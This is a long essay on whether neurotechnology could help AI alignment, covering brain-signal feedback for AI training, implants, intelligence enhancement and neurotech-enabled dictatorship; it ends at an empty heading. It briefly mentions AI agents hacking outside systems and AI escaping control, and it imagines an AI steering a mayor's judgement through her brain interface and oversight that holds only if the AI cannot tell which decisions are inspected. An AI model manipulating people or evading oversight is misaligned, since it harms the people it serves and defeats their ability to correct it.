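In January 2023, sixteen researchers and specialists spent two hours listing ways that neurotechnology could help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* sorts their ideas into six groups, including enhancing people, emulating brains and using brain activity as a reward for AI. The participants judged the most helpful ideas to be the least feasible and the slowest. Their rankings are a rough guide at best, because each small group ranked the ideas on a single measure, and the organisers filled in the cost ranking themselves when nobody joined that group.

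*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a much longer survey, includes two ideas close to Long's. Trainers who check each step of an AI's reasoning, as well as its final answer, could add brain data about the steps people take when they reason. Researchers might also infer the brain's "loss functions", the quantities it reduces as it learns, which could help developers decide what to build into an AI.

Thorsten Zander is the most persistent advocate of richer feedback. He coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that detects a user's mental state without any effort on their part. Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* reports that he believes such devices may be the most concrete path to solving alignment. He also warns that social networks could use people's unconscious reactions to manipulate them. His company, Zander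 Labs, promotes the technology for AI training in *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, so he has a commercial interest in his claim about alignment.

For *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) recorded people in the laboratory through 64 scalp electrodes as they read texts that were meant to provoke a moral judgement or that contained a deliberate error. They then trained decoders to recognise the reactions. Zander's group later tried decoders in spoken conversation with an AI. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) tested only four people, but its results show how hard it is to link a brain signal to a particular feeling.

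For two of the four participants, the researchers trained a decoder to detect mental effort by comparing recordings of them subtracting and resting. The two then competed in a spelling contest run by an AI, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". Decoded effort rose clearly over the ten rounds for one person, while for the other it rose until about the seventh round and then fell, perhaps because he gave up.

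The other two watched a cursor jump around a grid and judged whether each jump took it closer to a target. A decoder learned to tell good jumps from bad ones with 67% and 64% accuracy, while guessing would rarely exceed 56%. The researchers then used it while an AI spoke sentences whose endings varied in how expected they were. In one, a woman eating soup tastes mould. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout and did not clearly change at the important words. The researchers suspect that a surprising word and a cursor going the wrong way produce different reactions. Neither reaction is the same as disagreement, since people can be surprised by a true statement or accept a false one.

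*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results on an easier task. Ten people wearing electrode caps each judged 130 AI-generated images, pressing a button to show whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers with 80.7% accuracy from brain activity just before the press. The researchers then connected a decoder to an image generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model examined the image and rewrote the request for another attempt. The share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 3% to 28% with an older model, Stable Diffusion XL.

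Much of that gain may have come from the repeated attempts rather than the brain signals, because the researchers compared the final image with the first one, and several attempts usually beat one. A fairer test would give a second group the same number of rewrites without the cap. The cap detected only that something was wrong, so the language model had to infer what the problem was. The loop also adjusted the image generator's output without training the generator itself.

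Long's question about rating scales now has a rough answer. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so a reliable button supplies one bit per judgement. If a decoder is right with probability *p* and errs equally often in both directions, its yes-or-no verdict supplies

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

With *p* = 0.807, that is about 0.29 bits. A rating from 1 to 10 can provide up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, although people rarely use all ten numbers equally. The cap is therefore a worse source of the same information for someone who can press a button. It could be valuable to someone who can't, and Zhang and colleagues designed it mainly for people with severe paralysis or speech loss.

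Brain signals might still reveal more than whether a user liked an answer. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* found that dissatisfaction with a chatbot's answer showed up as an early, brief dip in fast brain waves, while satisfaction showed up later as a sustained rise in slow ones. If the two reactions are separate, a reader could have both to the same answer, and a yes-or-no button couldn't record both.

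Training robots is a more natural use of brain data, because rating every movement would be tiring. When people notice an error, their brains produce a brief electrical response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), a decoder turned that response into a probability, which became part of the robot's reward. Robots trained this way did about as well as those trained on detailed rewards that engineers designed by hand.

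These electrical signals are fleeting and easily disturbed, so *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) instead used infrared light to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface, and related the readings to how well an AI agent was performing. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) used such recordings to adjust three parts of a robot's training: the reward for a step, the estimate of the reward an action will eventually bring, and how often the robot revisits the step. This helps when an onlooker can see that the robot has made a mistake, but it would not help the engineer with the swaying footbridge if she found the AI's wrong answer convincing, because her brain would not register an error.

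### Training a model to match the brain

Researchers have also tested Long's idea of imitating thought, mostly with language. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov, Cho and colleagues trained several small language models on people's moral judgements, on brain scans of people making them, or on both. The training did not significantly improve the match between activity inside the models and the scans. The models were already old in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger model trained on more scans would learn.

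Results for speech models have been better. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained speech models to match brain activity recorded from several people. Here "brain alignment" means similarity between a model's activity and a brain's, not whether the model pursues what people intend. The trained models never did worse than the originals on other speech tasks, and they improved with more recordings. With enough data, they matched speech models that had learned from a language model instead of from brains. That is impressive for brain data, but developers can get a language model's internal activity far more cheaply than a person's.

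*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested the connection between brain resemblance and language ability by training models to resemble the brain less. They became worse at language than comparison models that kept the resemblance, while models trained to resemble the brain more did better than the comparison models. The original models, without this additional training, still did best in some settings. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes going much further by training large general-purpose models directly on brain data.

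These experiments are some evidence that brain recordings contain something useful for training. So far, though, the improvements have been in the models' ability with language. None of the experiments shows that a model became more honest or easier to correct.

### Would this speed up AI development too?

AI companies already want better language ability, and smarter people could build AI as well as study its safety. Benson-Tilsen sets out the case against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification and X-risk for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable. People who build AI can run many experiments, work in parallel and combine each other's ideas. Safety researchers have less to test, because many alignment problems will appear only in systems that do not exist yet. AI companies also offer more money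 and status. Regulation would benefit least from greater intelligence, because it depends on slow work such as persuading politicians. In the discussion below the essay, a reader points out that almost none of the millions of people with very high IQs work on the danger from AI, so raising everyone's IQ might produce very few more who do.

Even if smarter researchers sped up alignment and AI development equally, they would not change which finishes first. Suppose that, at the present pace, solving alignment would take 40 years and building dangerous AI would take 20. Doubling the speed of both would cut these to 20 and 10 years. In this example, alignment comes first only if enhancement speeds it up more than twice as much as it speeds up AI development.

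Benson-Tilsen had already argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancing human intelligence would, on balance, probably reduce the risk. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest possible. The second essay contains a good counterargument. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in intelligence in either direction could disrupt them.

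He also argues that extra intelligence should favour alignment, because doing good takes more ideas than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing one takes a great deal of knowledge. Building a superintelligence is also intellectually difficult, however, so the comparison supports his argument less than it seems to.

His stronger replies concern people's motives. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for collaborators by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the same argument and adds that smarter people might design better treaties. Smarter AI developers might also understand the danger and stop, but this is the weak point, since few of today's smartest people work on AI risk.

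The usual reply to the whole objection is that societies should speed up technologies that reduce risk and hold back those that add to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward this idea, called selective development, in 2002. For brain technology, it means funding projects that would help alignment more than they would help AI companies build stronger systems.

Someone then has to know in advance which projects those are. The 2023 workshop found the balance uncertain, and its organisers suggested that a technology that improves AI's abilities more than its alignment should perhaps not count as alignment work. By that standard, training speech models on brain data looks doubtful, but using brain recordings to test whether a finished model reasons as people do looks better, provided developers keep those recordings out of training.

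Selective development also requires control over who gets the results. The workshop's organisers noted that secrecy might be impossible if a project needs investors who expect access to the technology. Enhancement is even harder to restrict. Benson-Tilsen assumes that it would be open to everyone, because reserving it for people with approved aims would be unworkable and ethically fraught. Even if an alignment institute paid for the research, AI companies could hire most of the people it made smarter.

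A halt to AI development would remove the need to choose which approaches to back, but it would have to last. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years. The reader says Benson-Tilsen's answer is that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if dangerous AI is 40 or 50 years away. If it is nearer, governments would have to enforce a ban for a generation before the first enhanced researchers could start work.

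## The case that implants would add little and come too late

Merging people with AI, or making researchers cleverer with implants, would take devices far beyond today's. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reasons for doubting their value in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked which technologies might produce an intellect far above the human level. He thought brain-computer interfaces an unlikely route. His argument has four steps:

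1. Putting electrodes in a brain is dangerous, so healthy people would need a large gain to accept it.
2. People can already get most of the likely benefits through their eyes, ears and hands, with less risk and expense.
3. Sending more information into the brain would do little good unless the rest of the brain could process it.
4. A device that did the processing would have to do most of what a brain does. It would be a human-level AI, and nobody needs to put one of those inside a skull.

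### Surgery on healthy people

Bostrom listed infection, bleeding, shifting electrodes and cognitive decline among the complications of brain implants. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Cognitive decline should worry a healthy researcher most, because a slightly worse memory could cancel the gain that justified the operation. But the study is weak evidence about healthy researchers, because Parkinson's implants stimulate deep regions of a brain that is already ill, while Neuralink's threads sit in the outer layer and only record.

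More recent trials have not shown that healthy people could safely have implants. In their October 2026 review, Xing and colleagues warn against treating any type of implant as generally safe. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and there is little information from removed devices. Xing and colleagues also count it as a harm that people can come to depend on an implant and then lose what it did for them.

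Small trials cannot rule out uncommon but serious harms. Suppose 30 people receive an implant and none has a stroke. If the true risk were 10%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no strokes (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the trial shows only that the risk is probably below 10%. Showing with similar confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 people with no strokes, roughly thirty times the number who have received an implanted BCI in a trial.

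A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty. Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh used to operate a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. For him, moving a cursor by thinking was worth having a surgeon remove a circle of his skull. Someone with working hands would gain almost nothing from the same operation.

This is the step of Bostrom's argument that progress is most likely to weaken. Electrodes are getting smaller, and ultrasound might one day avoid surgery altogether. Medical use would also produce safety data that healthy volunteers don't yet have. People who believe they will otherwise lose any say over the future might accept a risk they would never take for a better memory. But even a harmless implant would have to offer something a phone does not.

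### What a screen already does

A phone comes close to providing the perfect recall, fast arithmetic and instant access to information that enthusiasts often mention as benefits of implants. As Bostrom put it, we don't need to "plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. The eye already sends the brain far more information each second than anyone can think about, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from it.

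Knowing something has an advantage over looking it up, however, because what a person knows can come to mind unprompted. The engineer with the swaying footbridge could find the dimensions of every chimney in the city on her phone, but only if she thought to look. An implant that gave her real knowledge would therefore offer more than a screen does. But she can already gain knowledge from a screen by studying, and the implant would have to improve on that.

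Another reply to Bostrom is that he focused on input, while people are much slower at output. They can read a page in a couple of minutes, but writing one may take an hour. An implant might therefore help with output even if it added nothing to what the eyes take in.

*Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that implants are restoring communication to people at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation. That is a remarkable achievement for someone who cannot speak, but it also means that implants are only now approaching what a healthy person can do by talking. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to beat keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels (*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*).

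Much of the time spent writing a page goes into deciding what to say. Faster output through an implant would help an architect who can picture a roof but needs all afternoon to draw it. It would be less help to a mayor whose AI is negotiating a water contract. Even if she could veto a clause in a tenth of a second, she would first have to work out which clause was dangerous.

### Making sense of the information

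Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an implant could teach people faster than reading does only if it connected new material to their thoughts, implicit beliefs and existing skills. Putting data somewhere in the brain would not be enough, because the eyes already do that well. Even if a thousand wind-tunnel measurements reached the engineer's brain in a second, she would still have to work out what they meant for her bridge.

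Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" of thought and belief, though they do not say that loading knowledge is impossible. Bostrom had a related doubt about downloading ideas from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

Brains can learn to use an unfamiliar signal, and Bostrom's third step would be too strong if it denied this. People with cochlear implants, for example, learn to understand speech from a much cruder signal than a healthy ear provides. But their brains already have regions that process sound, whereas no brain region has evolved to process an AI's internal calculations. Most implant users are also listening to a language they know or are growing up with.

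A designer could try to avoid the problem by sending less. Software might work out what the engineer needed and send her only that, such as the thought "check the chimney" when it would help. Her brain could easily handle such a short message, but an earpiece could deliver it too, which would make the implant unnecessary. To justify surgery, the device has to deliver something too rich for ordinary words and pictures, which her brain would again have difficulty processing.

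### Why put the AI in a skull?

Making sense of information involves almost the whole brain, so Bostrom concluded that a real upgrade would need a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considered another name for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He argued that anyone who had built such an AI could run it on a computer outside the body and skip the neurosurgery.

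This argument leaves out a possible stage between improving the brain and replacing it, when a device does some of the work and the brain does the rest. For a time, the combination could be better than either alone. In chess, once the favourite example, a competent player with a laptop used to be able to beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. With an implant, the program could check each move for blunders as the player thought of it.

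Readers of Bostrom's book argued about such teams in *SRG 4*, the notes and comments of an online reading group. One thought that people working with ever better AI could become intelligent without limit, and that such a team might keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the extra intelligence would come from the AI. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner has little to add, which supports the second reader's view. People may stay useful for longer in other kinds of work, but a partnership that depends on the AI's weaknesses becomes less valuable as the AI improves.

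A more important objection is that Bostrom was asking how someone might create a superintelligence, while Sutskever was asking how people could remain participants once powerful AI exists. An AI outside the mayor's skull may be just as clever as one implanted in it, but it leaves the mayor reading reports. The fourth step therefore does not refute the case for a merge. The third step is a more serious problem for that case, because the mayor's brain would have to make sense of whatever the AI sent.

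### Cyborg horses and racing cars

Yudkowsky and Soares think implants would lose to AI even if they worked. They compare people who hope to keep up with AI by using implants to someone in 1908, the year of Ford's Model T, who hopes to keep horses competitive by adding machinery to them. A cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the racing car, even if they had started up to twenty years before the first mass-market car. The horse's designers would have had to build around a living animal, while car designers could use whatever parts worked best.

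People would still be competing with AI after the first good implant arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a person could download experiences and run ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster while running a million computers. They also worry that a partial account of how the brain stores ideas might inspire AI researchers, and so speed up AI, before anyone could use it in an implant.

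The comparison is convincing about competition, but a person can sometimes supervise an AI without matching its speed. A football referee can spot fouls by players who run faster. Likewise, an implant might be worth having if it let an inspector properly understand one AI decision in a thousand. This would work only if the AI could not tell which decisions the inspector would examine, and if a bad decision could safely go uncorrected until someone found it. The implant would also have to be ready before the AI became too powerful to correct.

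### Two timetables

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and its first human patient received an implant more than seven years later, on 28 January 2024. By November 2026, more than 30 people had received one. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that when Neuralink announced a pivotal trial, it did not say how many people would take part or how long the study would last. Even a successful trial would not automatically let Neuralink sell the device.

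None of this work tests enhancement. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with paralysis and severe speech impairment, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss, but none for healthy volunteers. After ten years, the company is starting a pivotal trial of a device that reads movement signals, while the devices Sutskever has in mind would have to write understanding into the brain. Later implants may take less time to develop, because Neuralink already has a surgical robot and experience with patients, but they will also have to do something much harder.

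AI is advancing faster than implants. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that METR's time horizons, mostly for software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

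Suppose a trial of an enhancement implant takes five years. That is not especially long, since researchers followed the people with artificial touch for two to ten years. If METR's rate held throughout the trial, the number of doublings would be

60 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 17.

Time horizons would grow about 100,000-fold, from tasks that take one person 27 hours to tasks that would take one person about 1,400 working years. This calculation is not a forecast, because nobody could time a person on such a long task, and a trend measured over a few years may not last another five.

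A slower rate still leaves a large gap. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, the horizon would double between eight and nine times during a five-year trial, growing from 27 hours to about five working years. The volunteers would still have the implants they started with, although engineers could update the software.

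In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed an earlier version of METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same is true of the 3.6-month figure, five years would contain between 15 and 19 doublings. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at METR's rate.

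The gain in ability from each doubling is harder to estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Seventeen doublings are therefore not equal steps in ability, and no existing test shows how difficult the later ones would be.

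*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a bigger problem with benchmarks, that they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. It uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of that size would make little difference to the comparison with implants, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that slower growth continues, implant developers have more time than the calculation suggests.

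### Too late for what?

Whether implants would come too late depends on when people would need them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in his field think the most extreme risks are a few years away, though many of their premises remain hotly contested. Neuralink took more than a few years to reach its first patient. If these forecasts are even roughly right, enhancement implants will not help anyone supervise the first AI systems that could escape human control.

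This objection is weaker against Sutskever's argument, which assumes that AIs will care about people. If they do, an implant that arrived in 2050 could still be in time to keep people involved. It would come too late for a plan that relied on implants to make the first powerful AIs safe.

AI might also speed up the development of implants. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, predicts that within a decade neural interfaces will be among the most transformative uses of AI. It describes better decoding for people who cannot speak or move, and stimulation that adjusts to a patient's brain activity. These are medical devices used under clinical supervision, so even this optimistic essay does not predict enhancement in that time.

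AI can speed up the design of an implant more easily than its trials. Suppose an implant needs five years of design and five of trials. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall from ten years to five and a half, and faster design could never bring it below five. Slow changes, like those in the touch experiments, show up only when researchers follow people for years. Regulators could accept shorter trials in an emergency, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. But a vaccine trial can show within months whether people are catching the disease, while scarring around an electrode may take much longer to cause problems.

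AI research has fewer delays of this kind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Still, an AI that speeds up both fields will probably help AI research sooner, because a new model can go into use without surgery or years of follow-up.

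A long enough halt to AI development would help implants more than designing them faster would. Judging by how long Neuralink has taken with a simpler device, enhancement implants would probably need a halt of at least ten years to mature, and longer if nobody finds out how to load knowledge into a brain.

So far, AI companies have talked about slowing down more than they have done it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside systems. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A five-year implant trial would last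 more than forty times as long. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

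## The case that enhancement would add to the danger

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that implants would help enough or arrive soon enough. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, worries about what would follow if they worked. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) and *ASI existential risk* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that the basic danger comes from understanding the world very deeply, and that it matters much less whether an AI or a person has that understanding.

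### Knowledge that cures and kills

Nielsen's main example is quantum mechanics. It helped to create modern molecular biology, new materials and the computer chip, and it also helped to create nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. His argument against enhancement has four premises:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good, and nobody can reliably separate the two.
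2. Some future discovery may be a recipe for ruin, Nielsen's term for a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most or all people.
3. More intelligence brings such discoveries sooner, whether it comes from a computer or from an improved brain.
4. Somebody would use the recipe, and institutions might not adapt in time to stop them.

Nielsen concludes that brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement would probably increase the danger. He acknowledges that they might help against an AI that had escaped human control. But a perfectly obedient AI working for a doomsday cult could also do terrible damage, and so could a brilliant person working for one.

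Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group, was such a cult. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated and some trained in science. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, but their attacks had only limited success. The case supports the fourth premise, because it shows that some people with scientific training will work towards mass killing. It also suggests that the group would have killed more people if it had been more skilled.

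The cheaper and easier the recipe is to follow, the more people could use it. Suppose one person in a million would be willing to use it. If only 1,000 people had the skill, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 0.1%. If ten million people could follow it, about ten would be willing. Finding the recipe might take one exceptional mind, but ordinary people could then use it. Restricting enhancement to a few researchers would therefore give limited protection if one of their discoveries leaked.

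The second premise resembles an idea in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his optimistic version of this scenario, governments confiscate glass and execute people for possessing it.

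Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He attributes the danger to three features of today's world. Police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, countries cannot reliably cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Nielsen's version is narrower because it is limited to technologies that are inexpensive and easy to make, which Bostrom's black ball need not be.

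Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Bostrom leaves his hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen expects people to find one eventually under present institutions, but he admits that this is an intuition and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more than economists do. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns about the downsides of relying on heavy governance. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for his view, because much greater intelligence would explore possibilities that people have not reached.

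The argument also applies less strongly to enhanced people than to AI. Nielsen expects that anyone who can build one superintelligence could run a million copies, each a thousand times faster, but nobody can copy an enhanced researcher. If superintelligence is coming soon anyway, enhanced researchers would add little to the pace of discovery. They would matter far more if governments halted AI and brilliant people spent decades on alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Those people would then be a main source of new discoveries, including dangerous ones.

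### Would cleverer people be wiser?

Enhanced people might recognise a dangerous discovery and leave it alone, but warning others would spread knowledge of it. Scientists have shown similar restraint with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Several had been working on the basic elements out of curiosity, but they came to fear that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria. In 2024 they gave up the work and joined colleagues in publishing a warning, which also tells less careful people where to look. Bostrom describes the same dilemma for the physicist Leo Szilard, who could persuade colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions only by explaining the danger to them.

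Newton pursued alchemy despite his great intelligence, so intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. niplav suggests that people also need wisdom, the ability to see that they should not be doing something, but allows that wisdom may not be a separate quality. Perhaps the people who build advanced AI have not encountered the right arguments, in which case greater intelligence would help them work through more arguments.

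Psychologists have found that intelligence correlates with some kinds of good judgement. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave 360 people a set of decision problems. People who did well tended to score higher on tests of mental ability and to report fewer bad experiences that better decisions might have prevented.

Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own opinion, and found that it had little connection with intelligence. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately when it was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about gun control, they divided along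 political lines more than others did. Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found political bias, but did not find that skill with numbers made it worse.

A scientist deciding whether to abandon her life's work needs the kind of judgement that seems least connected with intelligence. But these studies are only indirect evidence about enhancement, because they compared different people and none tested whether raising a person's intelligence changes that person's judgement.

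Cleverer people might also build better defences. Fire resembles a recipe for ruin in that one person can start a fire at no cost and kill many others. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014 and lost $55 billion to it. People can live with a cheap means of destruction if they keep paying for protection, but they had thousands of years to learn how to protect themselves from fire. Bostrom likewise thinks that a new protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. The outcome depends on whether the protection comes before the weapon, and enhancement would speed up work on both.

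Greater intelligence could also improve cooperation. Gordon and Seth suggest that many enhanced people might coordinate better on problems such as disease and climate change. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found some support for this in a repeated game where each player gains by cheating once but loses if both keep cheating. Groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate much more often. However, the players expected to meet the same partner again, which gave them a reason to cooperate that someone who wants to end civilisation would lack.

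### A dictatorship that could not end

Bostrom thinks full protection against black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Brain-computer interfaces might one day extend that surveillance to people's thoughts. According to an argument published in 2020, the interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent.

Dictatorships have usually ended through foreign conquest, popular revolt or betrayal by insiders. Nuclear weapons already deter conquest. A brain interface that could read thoughts would expose rebels and disloyal officials before they acted, and one that could write to the brain might punish disloyal thoughts or replace them with affection for the ruler. Democracies could still collapse into dictatorship, but no dictatorship would turn back into a democracy, so more and more countries would become dictatorships over several centuries.

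The argument comes with an estimate of the chance that this happens to the whole world within a hundred years. The estimate is the product of five guesses: that the technology arrives (70%), that some government uses it to control its population (30%), that such rule spreads worldwide (5%), that it reaches nearly everyone (90%) and that it lasts indefinitely (90%).

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0085, or a little under 1%.

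For comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a lasting world dictatorship in the next thousand years, or about 0.5% per century. The estimate here depends heavily on numbers that nobody can check. If the chance of worldwide spread were 1% instead of 5%, the result would fall to about 0.17%, well below Caplan's figure.

Present devices fall far short of what the argument needs.

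| What a regime would need | What exists |
|---|---|
| Devices in most of the population | About a hundred people with implanted BCIs in clinical trials, many more with stimulators for Parkinson's disease, and headsets that anyone can take off |
| Decoding of private thoughts in people who resist | Decoding of attempted speech, and some imagined words, in patients who help to train the decoder |
| Detection of hostility to the government | Rough detection of satisfaction or error in laboratory tasks |
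| Creation of loyalty to a chosen person or idea | Stimulation that changes some patients' general mood |
| Reliable control for a lifetime | A few implants that have worked for up to ten years under medical supervision |

People's ability to resist is a serious obstacle to reading their thoughts against their will. Tang, LeBel and colleagues came close to reading thought without surgery in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in a brain scanner listening to stories. A decoder trained on these recordings could then give the gist of new stories, including ones the volunteers only imagined telling. But the volunteers could defeat it by doing something else in their heads, such as naming animals. Training time is becoming less of a barrier, since two of the researchers have cut it to about an hour by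 starting from other people's recordings.

A crude detector would also flag many loyal people. Suppose a regime scans a million citizens, of whom 1,000 are secretly disloyal, and the detector is right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the electrode cap that predicted whether people liked an image. It would flag 800 disloyal citizens and 199,800 loyal ones, so only about one in 250 flagged people would be disloyal. Such a detector would be of little use to a regime that wanted accurate information, but a brutal regime might still use it, because fear of the machine could keep people quiet even if it worked badly.

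One reader of the 2020 argument replied that complex thoughts are much harder to read than signals from the eye, because they differ so much from brain to brain. He expected human-level AI to arrive before devices that could control people's thoughts. He also pointed out that free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. Inspectors might check that soldiers were sincere when they swore to defend the constitution, and national leaders might prove to each other that they had no secret weapons or AI programmes.

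If the last idea worked, countries could trust each other's promises, which would repair one of the weaknesses on Bostrom's list and so reduce the danger that Nielsen describes. But each country would have to trust the device and whoever ran it. Besides showing that a president is lying about a treaty, the device could also be used to show that a journalist is lying about her sources.

### Letting others write to a brain

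Like a dictatorship, an AI with goals of its own or the company that maintains an implant could misuse the ability to stimulate a brain. niplav argues that people have some natural protection against persuasion because their ancestors long dealt with others who tried to manipulate them through speech. Nothing comparable prepared the brain for hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. niplav also doubts that restricting the device to a few brain regions would make it safe, because those regions do not work in isolation.

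Suppose the mayor's AI is trying to get her to approve a bad water contract. If it writes a misleading report, she can put the report aside, show it to a colleague or come back to it the next day. If it can change how convincing the contract feels through her brain-computer interface, she will examine the clauses with the brain it has altered. Her colleague could still ask her to explain the contract, and a weak explanation would be a warning sign, but this check fails if the colleague uses the same device.

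Gordon and Seth worry that finer control over the brain could let outsiders change what a person wants as well as what they do. They trace this possibility to the 1930s, when the surgeon Wilder Penfield found that stimulating particular places in the brain could make a patient want to move. Consent would offer limited protection. Someone might sensibly ask for an implant to end an addiction, but if she later asks for a further change, the implant may have caused that wish. Nielsen adds that regulators as well as companies might use this control to reshape people's thinking.

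### What stimulation has done to patients

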